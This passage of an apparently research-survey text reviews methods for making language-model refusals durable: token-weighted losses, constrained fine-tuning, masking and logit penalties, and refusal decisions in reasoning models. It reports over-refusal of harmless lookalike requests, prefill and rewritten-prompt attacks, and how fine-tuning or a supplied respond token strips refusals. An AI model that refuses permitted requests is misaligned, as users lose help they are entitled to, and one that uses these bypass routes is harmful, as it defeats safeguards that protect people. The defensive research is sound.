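$$w_t=\underbrace{\left(1-\frac{H_{32}}{\log 32}\right)}_{\text{teacher's confidence}}\times\underbrace{\bigl(1-p_S(y^*_t)\bigr)}_{\text{student's error}},\qquad \tilde w_t=\frac{L\,w_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}w_i}$$

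The second formula scales the weights so that they average 1 over a response of *L* tokens. If the teacher assigns 97% probability to one word and 3% to another, the first factor is 0.96. If the student assigns the first word only 5%, the second factor is 0.95 and the product is 0.91. If the student assigns it 90%, the product falls to 0.10.

Standard fine-tuning already emphasizes tokens that the student predicts badly. The student's factor, 1 − *p*, strengthens that emphasis, but only where the teacher's confidence is high.

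Qin and colleagues tested the weights on four models, two sets of harmful requests and both ways of writing the response. Attack success fell in all sixteen comparisons. The table shows averages over ten languages on one of the sets, MultiJail, when the student wrote the responses.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Teacher and student weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
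| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The pattern is similar to that of the reward-based weights. Most of the improvement comes from changing the contexts and targets, and weighting the tokens adds a little more. Not every weighting scheme helps. On Qwen-3-8B, attack success was 12.2% with one existing adaptive scheme, which is worse than with equal weights, and 10.9% with another.

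The team also asked GPT-4o to mark the safety-critical parts of 1,000 responses without showing it the weights. For Qwen-3-8B, the marked tokens had an average weight of 0.189 before scaling, and the others 0.112. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.182 and 0.117. The marked parts included refusals, judgements about legality and suggestions of safer help, so the higher weights are not limited to apologies. But the formula doesn't refer to safety, so punctuation would also get extra weight if the teacher's and student's predictions for it differed and the teacher's were confident.

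### Does the model learn about harm or about a word?

Two models trained to say "sorry" could behave identically on harmful requests for different reasons. One might recognise harm and say "sorry" in order to refuse, while the other might have learned to say it whenever a request looks alarming. The two models should behave differently on requests in other languages and on harmless requests that look harmful.

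Results in other languages suggest that the model recognises harm rather than reacting to trigger words. The DeRTa team trained LLaMA3-70B on English data, then tested it with 200 crime-related prompts in each of English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports that the model stayed safe in all five. A rule tied to English trigger words should have failed on the Chinese prompts. However, the test covers only well-resourced languages and doesn't compare the model with one given ordinary safety tuning, which might also have worked across languages.

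Qin and colleagues give stronger evidence, since six of their ten test languages were absent from training. On Swahili, one of the six, the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen-3-8B's rate was still 67.6%, but 61 points of that were invalid answers, which the test counts as successful attacks, and only 6.7 were unsafe answers. In another experiment, the team showed the teacher a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and the instruction to reason. After training, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was 11.6% instead of 2.0%, and its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2 to 18.6. The team suspects that the student learned a shortcut. Copying the form of a refusal evidently worked less well than learning from a model that had worked out why to refuse.

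DeRTa's 64% over-refusal on harmless lookalikes supports the less flattering explanation, that the model is reacting to alarming wording. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trace some of this tendency to the refusal sentence. They split training refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that follow it, then trained base models on different arrangements of the two, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones for each model. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with MaliciousInstruct as the harmful set and XSTest as the harmless one.

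| Safety responses in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Reasons, then statement | 4% | 60% |
| Statement only | 2% | 48% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 5% | 80% |

Moving the same sentence from the beginning to the end raised the share of harmless requests answered by 21 points, and removing it raised the share by 32 points. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. On four tests that include disguised requests, attacks on Llama succeeded on average 25% of the time after training on the refusal statement alone, 20% after training on the reasons alone and 21% after training on both. Training on the refusal statement alone gave the least protection against disguised requests and still caused more false refusals than training on reasons.

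The statement can't be the whole cause, because adding reasons after it made Llama refuse more lookalikes than the statement did alone. Its position seems to matter too. A model that must refuse in its first few words has to decide before it has written anything about the request, and the easiest basis for that decision is an alarming verb.

Deleting a sentence is also a stronger change than giving it a weight of 0, because deletion removes it from the context used to predict later tokens. The experiment doesn't directly measure what a larger weight on "sorry" would do, but it gives good reason to expect more false refusals.

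The false refusals seem tied more to a fixed way of starting an answer than to one particular word. The same statement caused fewer of them at the end of a response than at the beginning, and Kim and Kim report that formulaic openings can make models more sensitive to superficial cues even without refusal wording.

These results fit together if recognising harm is separate from deciding how readily to act on it. The response-tuning experiments of An and colleagues suggested that pretraining supplies much of the recognition. Extra "sorry" targets mostly lower how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses. This would explain why DeRTa reduced harmful answers but increased false refusals, and why 200 borderline examples could undo most of that increase without losing much of the reduction in harmful answers. The examples taught the model where the boundary lies, which it can't learn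 from extra weight on refusal words.

### Choosing the words to weight

A developer who weights refusal words by hand also has to choose the words, which differ between models. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compares the openings of safe responses to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama models often began with "I can't", Mistral models with "It's important to note" and Qwen models with "I'm sorry". Extra weight on "sorry" would do little for data written in Mistral's style. Qwen's common openings also included "I'm really sorry to hear", which usually introduces sympathy.

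The first token is often a worse choice for extra weight. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured one aligned model's predictions on 658 rewritten prompts that it didn't visibly refuse. The geometric average of its probability was about 25% for "I" but about one in 4,300 for the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." Most answers to such prompts that begin with "I" are evidently not refusals, so a large weight on that token would partly train the model to begin answers with "I".

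The methods of Zhao and Qin compute token weights from the models' own predictions instead of using a fixed list. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also scores tokens automatically, but uses the scores to keep safety-related probabilities stable during later fine-tuning.

### Refusal as a separate token

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) avoid the ambiguity of ordinary words by adding special tokens to the vocabulary. They put a refuse token before every refusal in the training data and a respond token before every other answer. The model learns to predict the right token first and then write a matching answer. The training loss is the usual one, with no extra weight on any token.

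The benefit comes after training. The model's probability for the refuse token is a score for how much the request calls for a refusal, and the developer can choose the threshold *T* above which the software inserts that token:

$$\text{refuse if}\quad p_\theta(\text{refuse token}\mid x)>T$$

If the score for a request is 0.3, the model answers it at a threshold of 0.5 and refuses it at 0.1. Moving the threshold changes the refusal rate without retraining, whereas a developer who has built the rate into token weights has to retrain the model to change it.

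Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3 8B base model on ordinary conversations, plus about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble the refused requests but should be answered. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 it should answer. The F1 score combines missed and mistaken refusals into one number, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | F1 score | Mistaken refusals |
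|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals, with the new tokens | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast examples, with the new tokens | 0.940 | 13.3% |

Contrast examples did more than the tokens to prevent mistaken refusals, as they had for DeRTa. Without these examples, the tokens slightly increased mistaken refusals, so clearly labeling the decision to refuse helps mainly when the training data include examples of where that decision should change.

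The team also trained a version with a separate refuse token for each of five kinds of request. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two of these kinds raised the refusal rate for questions with no determinate answer from 85.6% to 93.6%, while mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single refuse token, the same threshold raised mistaken refusals to 22.8%. The results are more informative about other reasons to decline, such as missing information, than about safety, because models refused more than 99% of the harmful requests in the test with or without the tokens.

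The model's answer doesn't always match the token before it. After the refuse token, 29 of 1,048 answers did not count as refusals, many because the model gave a disclaimer and then a reasonable summary of the facts. After the respond token, the model still refused in 46 of 323 cases. The scores were also imperfectly calibrated. On one measure, the average gap between predicted and actual refusal rates was 0.13, and a simple rescaling of the probabilities reduced it to 0.08.

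Jain and colleagues assume a user who isn't trying to get around the system. Their tokens place the whole choice between refusing and answering at the first position of the answer, where shallow refusal is weakest. They note that someone able to supply the respond token could use it to avoid a refusal. A hosted service can block this, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

The per-position loss could use such a token as its target instead of "sorry". The developer could then set a threshold that applies throughout the answer, and the target would no longer also be an ordinary English word. The reset marker that Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained is a step in this direction, though each of their examples teaches only one reset. The developer would still need borderline examples just as much, including harmless answers that touch on alarming subjects halfway through, because the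 model would now also decide whether to refuse there.

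## Protecting refusals when an aligned model is fine-tuned again

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model again for their own tasks, such as summarising chats. This can weaken the model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. Loss masks, token weights and limits on how much training can change each prediction can reduce the damage.

### How harmless data can do damage

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets, Samsum (summaries of chats) and SQL Create Context (database queries written from questions), and recorded the gradient at each position in the answer. In both, the first few tokens produced by far the largest gradients. The aligned model had learned to open helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. The model therefore predicts their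 first words badly, which makes the gradients there large.

The model's attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose almost at once.

| Training data | Before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |

Nearly nine tenths of the damage came in the first ten steps, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that these large updates generalise too far, so that teaching the model not to say "Sure" to ordinary requests also makes it less likely to say "I cannot" to harmful ones. The timing fits this hypothesis, but they did not test it by changing only the openings of the training answers.

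Harmful data cause the same early shift more directly, because each harmful answer begins with a word that competes with the refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmful examples, it lost most of its refusals within six steps, and its KL divergence from the original model was largest at the first few tokens.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports an experiment that supports part of the hypothesis. Training a model on its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly did much less harm than training it on the answers supplied with the datasets. A model's own answers open with tokens that it already gives high probability, so the opening gradients should be small. But the tokens at every later position are also easier for it to predict, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the opening.

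Other researchers attribute the damage to more general causes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material overwrites older behaviour, and borrows remedies from continual-learning research. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares harmless examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety. For one aligned model, choosing the 100 least conflicting examples lowered attack success from 83.0% to 54.2%, still very high. Conflict therefore affects how severe the damage is, but ordinary parameter drift is enough to cause it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that aligned models sit in a small safe region of parameter space that later training can push them out of.

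These accounts can all be partly right, since large gradients on the opening tokens may be one reason models drift so quickly. Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, attack success on StrongREJECT was 1.6% before Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to sort news articles by topic and 1.3% afterward.

### A token weight that shrinks as the model moves

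If the damage happens at the opening tokens, limiting how far their probabilities can move should prevent much of it. Qi and colleagues designed a loss to do this. For each token *y*ₜ in a training answer, they measure how far the new model has fallen below the frozen aligned model:

$$\Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

They then replace the ordinary penalty with

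$$\ell_t=\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\bigr)$$

where βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position *t*. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. Differentiating ℓₜ with respect to Δₜ gives 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The aligned model is frozen, so the gradient of Δₜ is just the gradient of the ordinary penalty, −log π_θ. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_t=w_t\,\nabla_\theta\bigl(-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),\qquad w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

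Here ρₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model. Training with the constrained loss is therefore ordinary training with token weights that change as the model learns. At the start, ρₜ and the weight are both 1 for every token. A token's weight falls as the token becomes more likely, and a larger β makes it fall faster.

Suppose the aligned model gives a training token a probability of 0.001. The table shows its weight as fine-tuning raises that probability.

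| Probability now | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.5 | Weight with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

When the token's probability is 0.1, ordinary training would still push its logit up with a strength of 0.9. Setting β = 2 removes almost all of that push, while β = 0.1 leaves about three quarters of it.

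The weight depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the constraint mostly affects tokens to which the aligned model gave a low probability. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can at most double, so with β = 2 its weight never falls below 0.4. This helps protect refusals because an aligned model gives a low probability to an agreeable opening after a harmful request. The loss only limits how quickly training on the customer's data can move the model away from its aligned behavior, so it needs no refusals or harmful requests of its own.

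As β approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. As β grows, the weight approaches 2 for a token below its original probability and 0 for one above it. Qi and colleagues prove that in the large-β limit, the loss is lowest only when the new model matches the aligned one. The proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary sometimes appears as the target in each context. Real data usually supply only one target per context, and the loss is then lowest whenever the new model gives that target at least its original probability.

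### Strong constraints on five tokens

In the main experiments, β was 0.5 for the first token of the answer, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Qi and colleagues don't say why the first token gets a weaker constraint than the next four, but the choice makes sense for harmless tasks. A database query has to start with a word that was unlikely under the aligned model, and once given that word, the model can predict the next few much better.

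They compared this setting with one that uses the same β at every position, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The "obedience" data are 100 examples that teach the model to describe itself as completely obedient. The last column comes from separate runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Constraint | Attack success, harmful data | Attack success, obedience data | Maths accuracy, maths data |
|---|---|---|---|
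| None (standard training) | 88.9% | 79.5% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 8.1% | 37.4% |

Strongly constraining every token kept the model safe but severely damaged its maths performance, which had been 25.5% before any fine-tuning. Constraining five tokens kept most of the safety and about three quarters of the gain in accuracy. On the two harmless datasets from the earlier experiment, this setting lowered task performance by at most 1.6 points.

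The results show that a developer can protect refusals without constraining the whole answer. They are weaker evidence that the first five tokens matter more than the others, because a moderate constraint on every token worked nearly as well on harmful data and lost less than three points of maths accuracy. The results don't include a model with a weak constraint on the first five tokens and a strong one on the rest, which should lose its refusals if safety depends on the opening.

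### How much of the protection came from warm-up

The constrained runs also used warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, while standard training did not. Qi and colleagues added it because every weight in the constrained loss is 1 at the start of training, so the first updates would otherwise be as damaging as ordinary ones. A separate ablation on the same model measured attack success for both losses, with and without warm-up.

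| Training data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On Samsum, warm-up accounted for nearly all of the safety improvement. Without the constraint, it cut attack success from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the summaries were as good as before. The constraint without warm-up did not reduce attack success. On the database queries, either measure alone was enough. Qi and colleagues conclude that the safety improvement comes mostly from the constrained loss, which is true for harmful data but not for harmless data.

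Warm-up only roughly halves the total learning rate over the first ten steps, and hundreds of steps at the full rate follow. The model can evidently learn to summarise without losing its refusals, provided the early updates aren't too large. The optimiser probably contributes to the problem. With AdamW, which these experiments used, the first update moves almost every parameter by the full learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small, so large gradients on the opening tokens affect the direction of that update more than its size.

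The result therefore fits the hypothesis about opening tokens, but a simpler explanation could also be that the first few steps were too big. Results from Gemma-1.1-7B-IT also support the simpler explanation. Qi and colleagues trained it at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, and without any protection, the three harmless datasets raised its attack success rate from 1.8% to no more than 2.9%. The learning rate may not be the reason, though, because Gemma is a different model. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the abrupt start but begin every training answer with the aligned model's usual opening phrase. If refusals survived, that would suggest the mismatch in openings had caused the earlier loss of refusals.

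Training on recovery examples also made Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals more durable. Attacks on the trained model succeeded only 2.1% of the time after standard fine-tuning on Samsum, without warm-up or constraint, but still succeeded 55.2% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful data. These figures are for plain requests. Refusals deeper in an answer may be more fragile, as suggested by Gemma-2-9B, where the effect of recovery training collapsed after 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

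Tests of the constrained loss on newer models have given uneven results. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used school maths mixed with 10% harmful examples.

| Model | Attack success, standard | Attack success, constrained | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 10.9% | 81.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.5% | 61.3% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.5% | 26.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% |

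Qwen became much safer, but its maths score did not improve on the 56.6% it had before training. Llama learned the maths but lost most of its safety. The paper presents a rival method, and its listed settings include no warm-up, so the constraint may not have been tested under the conditions it needs.

### Masking the tokens that look unsafe

A blunter way to protect the opening is to exclude it from the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, tried masking the first five tokens of every answer. The model became safer than after standard training but worse at its task, because the mask can remove the token the model most needs to learn, as in their example of a multiple-choice answer that begins with "D". They also found that some later tokens shifted the model towards unsafe behaviour, and masking only the opening leaves those in the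 loss.

Their alternative, TOSS, picks the tokens to mask by comparing two reference models. They train one on harmful examples and the other on useful ones, and score each token of the customer's data by

$$S(y_t)=\log\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{useful}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A token with a probability of 0.4 under the harmful model and 0.02 under the useful one scores log 20, or about 3. TOSS masks the highest-scoring 10% of tokens across the whole dataset. Because it ranks all the tokens together, it can mask most of a harmful answer and none of a harmless one. Masking a fixed share of every answer worked much less well.

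The training data combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge win rates against a model given standard training on the same data, so 50% means no difference. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Tokens removed from the loss | Win rate on harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | Win rate on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
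| Whole examples judged unsafe (SEAL) | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| The 10% scored most unsafe (TOSS) | 87.5% | 68.4% |

TOSS improved both safety and task performance, while the fixed mask did not improve both. The random mask, a control, was nearly as safe on this model as removing whole examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the random mask made no difference to safety, while TOSS won 69.9% of comparisons.

Win rates can make a model look safer than it is. In a version of the experiment with added privacy-related harms, TOSS won 90.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, but its attack success rate was still 53.0%, down from 87.6%. That rate may be too high because it is measured by searching for stock refusal phrases, and some of the TOSS model's answers refuse without them, in the tone of someone talking to a small child. Even so, a mask chosen this way leaves a model trained on many harmful examples much less safe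 than it was before that training.

The method also depends on how well the harmful reference model is trained. When Li and colleagues trained that model on only 500 harmful examples, TOSS left Llama-2-7B-Chat slightly less safe than standard training did. Adding the customer's most suspicious examples to the reference model's training data, in two rounds, raised the win rate on HEx-PHI from 43.8% to 73.9%. This might be practical for a service that fine-tunes models for customers, but a small company with harmless data would have to train two extra models when warm-up might already have fixed the problem.

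### Holding refusal words in place

TOSS removes targets but doesn't otherwise limit how the model changes. Two other methods keep every target and add a penalty when the model's predictions for certain words drift.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* presents a method called PACT. It identifies the 50 tokens whose probability is, on average, furthest above the base model's when an aligned Qwen model refuses harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Raising the scores of all 50 during generation cut the success rate of attacks on a model from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens did not help.

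During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty at every position of the answer, restricted to these tokens. Its target is the aligned model's distribution, reweighted by each token's safety score *V*(*v*):

$$p^{\text{safety}}_{\text{ref}}(v)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,V(v)}{\sum_{u}p_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x,y_{<t})\,V(u)}$$

PACT applies this reweighting only to the target, so the penalty isn't zero even before the model changes. If two tokens are equally likely and one has three times the safety score of the other, their target shares are 75% and 25%. It therefore pushes the model towards refusal words as well as preserving them, which may be why some models ended up safer than they started.

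Harmful training examples are a problem for any method that copies an aligned model, because the aligned model is given the same harmful answer as the model in training, and a shallow tendency to refuse weakens as that answer goes on. PACT mixes in predictions that the aligned model makes from the answer without the user's request. The researchers added PACT's components one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and news data with 10% harmful examples.

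| Penalty | Accuracy | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With safety scores | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With answer-only predictions | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With less mixing later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

The choice of tokens helped, but changing what the aligned model reads helped more, particularly on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. On school maths with 10% harmful data, the full method kept Qwen's accuracy at 80.9%, close to the 81.7% from standard training, and cut attack success on HarmBench from 94.5% to 29.5%.

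Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a simpler penalty. They choose words from stock refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalise the squared change in each word's logit at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\bigl(z^{\text{aligned}}_{t,k}-z^{\text{new}}_{t,k}\bigr)^2$$

Here *T* is the number of positions and *k* runs over the chosen words. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. On Alpaca, standard LoRA raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 23.7%. Holding the logit of "I" kept the rate to 2.9%, and holding "cannot" kept it to 3.4%. Fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples gave a rate of 62.3% without the penalty and 0% with it. The model's loss on held-out Alpaca data rose only slightly, from 0.79 to between 0.80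 and 0.81.

This works surprisingly well, given that keeping a word's logit fixed does not keep its probability fixed. Suppose "I" has a logit of 10, "Sure" has a logit of 5, and there are no other words. If training raises "Sure" to 15 and leaves "I" at 10, the probability of "I" falls from 99.3% to 0.7%, but the penalty is zero.

Bach and Tran found that penalising randomly chosen words also made the model safer, which complicates the explanation. A word's logit depends on the model's final internal vector, so holding any word's logit steady at every position limits how far those vectors can move. The method may work largely by limiting drift in general, much as warm-up limits the early steps. PACT's ablation suggests that the choice of words still matters somewhat, since a penalty on 50 safety tokens beat one on the whole vocabulary. That study did not include a training run with 50 random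 tokens, which would be the fairer comparison.

Developers also have to set the strength of the penalty, λ. Bach and Tran generally use a larger λ for high-risk data and a smaller one for harmless data. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers may not know which kind of data it has.

### Anchoring the whole refusal

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, assume the worst about the customer's data. They fine-tuned five models that can write code on 300 harmful examples and left all of them in the loss. To counter these, their method, SafeHold, adds eight harmful requests of the provider's own and a fixed two-sentence refusal to every update:

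$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+0.6\cdot\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The middle term keeps *pᵢ*, the model's current distribution over the first token of its answer to request *i*, close to *qᵢ*, the original model's distribution. The last term is ordinary cross-entropy on every token of the refusal. The table shows averages over five models and, for attack success, over three sets of harmful coding requests.

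| Protection | Attack success | Coding problems solved (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before fine-tuning | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| None | 95.1% | 38.2% |
| Anchoring the first position | 71.9% | 36.7% |
| Anchoring, plus the refusal's first token | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| The whole refusal, no anchoring | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Anchoring, plus the whole refusal | 23.1% | 48.4% |

Training on the rest of the refusal, beyond the first token, made the biggest difference. Limiting the refusal loss to the first token did much worse, and in two of the five models it was less safe than anchoring alone. Too little training on the first token doesn't alone explain this gap, because the loss averages over the tokens it covers, so the limited version should give that token far more weight than the full version does. Strengthening the anchoring didn't close the gap either.

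Some of the other results warrant caution. Halving the weight on the refusal loss raised average attack success to about 49%, and doubling it raised it to about 38%, so the default happens to fall in the narrow range that works best. SafeHold's over-refusal on XSTest averaged only 2.7%, but the unprotected models reportedly refused 59% of the same harmless requests while complying with 95% of harmful ones, which is hard to explain. The coding scores measure an ability the models already had. They don't show how well a protected model would learn a customer's own task, because the training data contained no harmless task.

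Tian and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests again even when its answers still open with a refusal. A constraint on the opening tokens relies on the model's tendency to finish a refusal it has begun, and further training can weaken that tendency. The five-token constraint worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat because the fine-tuning data mainly changed how answers began. Where the data could also change what follows a refusal, the loss has to cover later tokens, and evaluators have to read the whole answer.

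## Refusals in models that reason first or do not write from left to right

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, often hundreds of tokens long, in which it can discuss the request before it begins its answer. A diffusion model can write later parts of its answer before the opening words. Researchers can use these models to test whether shallow refusal depends on the start of the answer or on whatever the model writes first.

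### Where a reasoning model decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for where the decision to refuse or comply occurs in four open models. Three are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 for two of them). The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers sampled five reasoning traces and five answers after each trace. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

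Fixing the reasoning trace substantially reduced the variation in answers for all four models, which wouldn't happen if they decided before reasoning. For example, if every answer after one trace scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, although this model refused so often that there was little variation to begin with.

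The team then took requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, kept longer and longer beginnings of the output, and regenerated the rest. The outcome settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after one sentence in the distilled Llama model. On a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the trace opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" and 0.00 when it opened with "someone is asking me how to". The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher.

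Another opening with "I'm trying to figure out" averaged only 0.18 in the Llama model, which is evidence against the idea that the model complies when it treats the task as its own and refuses when it notices a person asking. These requests were also chosen because their outcomes varied, so they don't show how often a single sentence determines whether the model refuses.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found signs of an even earlier decision. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a model would ultimately refuse, using its internal vector at the first reasoning token. Across four open models, the classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The signal appeared mostly at the end of the prompt.

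The two findings are compatible. If 90 of 100 requests always have the same outcome and the other 10 depend on the trace, a classifier that reads only the prompt can still be right about 95% of the time. Ri and colleagues' classifiers were less accurate than that, so the trace could still affect some outcomes.

Both studies suggest that later reasoning changes little. Ri and colleagues cut traces off at a fifth of their length and sampled eight answers from each. For each trace, they computed 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of answers that were refusals. This score is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 in every model, which could mean that answers split about 95 to 5 after every trace, or that they split evenly after a fifth of traces and agreed after the rest. They also found that about 74% of the apparent changes of direction in the reasoning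 came when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. None of the four models showed a reduction in both harmful answers and over-refusal when reasoning was turned on.

The first word of the reasoning trace is a poor predictor of refusal because the distilled models tested by Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) nearly always begin with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refuse. Yet changing that word can have a large effect. *First Token Matters* reports that replacing it with "Safety" or a similar single token reduced attack success on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in a Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen model. Longer safety phrases mostly did no better. In these models, then, the opening that strongly affects refusal is now that of the reasoning rather than the answer.

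### Loss on the reasoning, the answer or both

When a reasoning model is fine-tuned, the loss can cover both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning has 400 tokens, the refusal has 20 and all tokens are weighted equally, the reasoning gets 95% of the weight and the "I" that opens the refusal gets 0.24%. Masking the reasoning gives the refusal all the weight, but the model is then trained to refuse after the reasoning in the data without being trained to write such reasoning. In use, it has to refuse after its own reasoning.

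Ordinary refusal data contain no reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes what can go wrong when developers add an empty reasoning block to such data. If the block is included in the loss, the model is trained to skip reasoning. Masking the block keeps the format in the training examples without training the model to leave the block empty.

There is evidence that safety reasoning is worth including in the training data. When *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed it, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 29.5% to 44.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.1% to 33.7% in an 8-billion-parameter one, but fell slightly in a much smaller model. Because the experiment deleted the reasoning instead of only masking its loss, it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

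Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to start their reasoning on harmful requests with an eight-token phrase, "Let's think about safety first", and put no loss on anything after it. They compared this with training on direct refusals and with SafeChain, which trains on both safe reasoning and the answer. The table shows results for a distilled Llama model, with attack success in the first three rows.

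| Test | Original model | Direct refusals | Reasoning and answer | Safety opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 37.3% | 20.8% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Automatically rewritten requests (PAIR) | 95.0% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 26.3% |
| Agreeable opening prefilled in the reasoning | 18.1% | 25.7% | 15.9% | 8.6% |
| Competition maths solved (AIME 2024) | 53.3% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 50.0% |

The table shows that supervising eight tokens can be enough to change the answer that follows, but it doesn't isolate the effect of where the loss is applied, because the methods differed in both data and targets. The trained phrase also reappeared later in the reasoning, more than eight times per response on the rewritten requests, although training had placed it only at the start.

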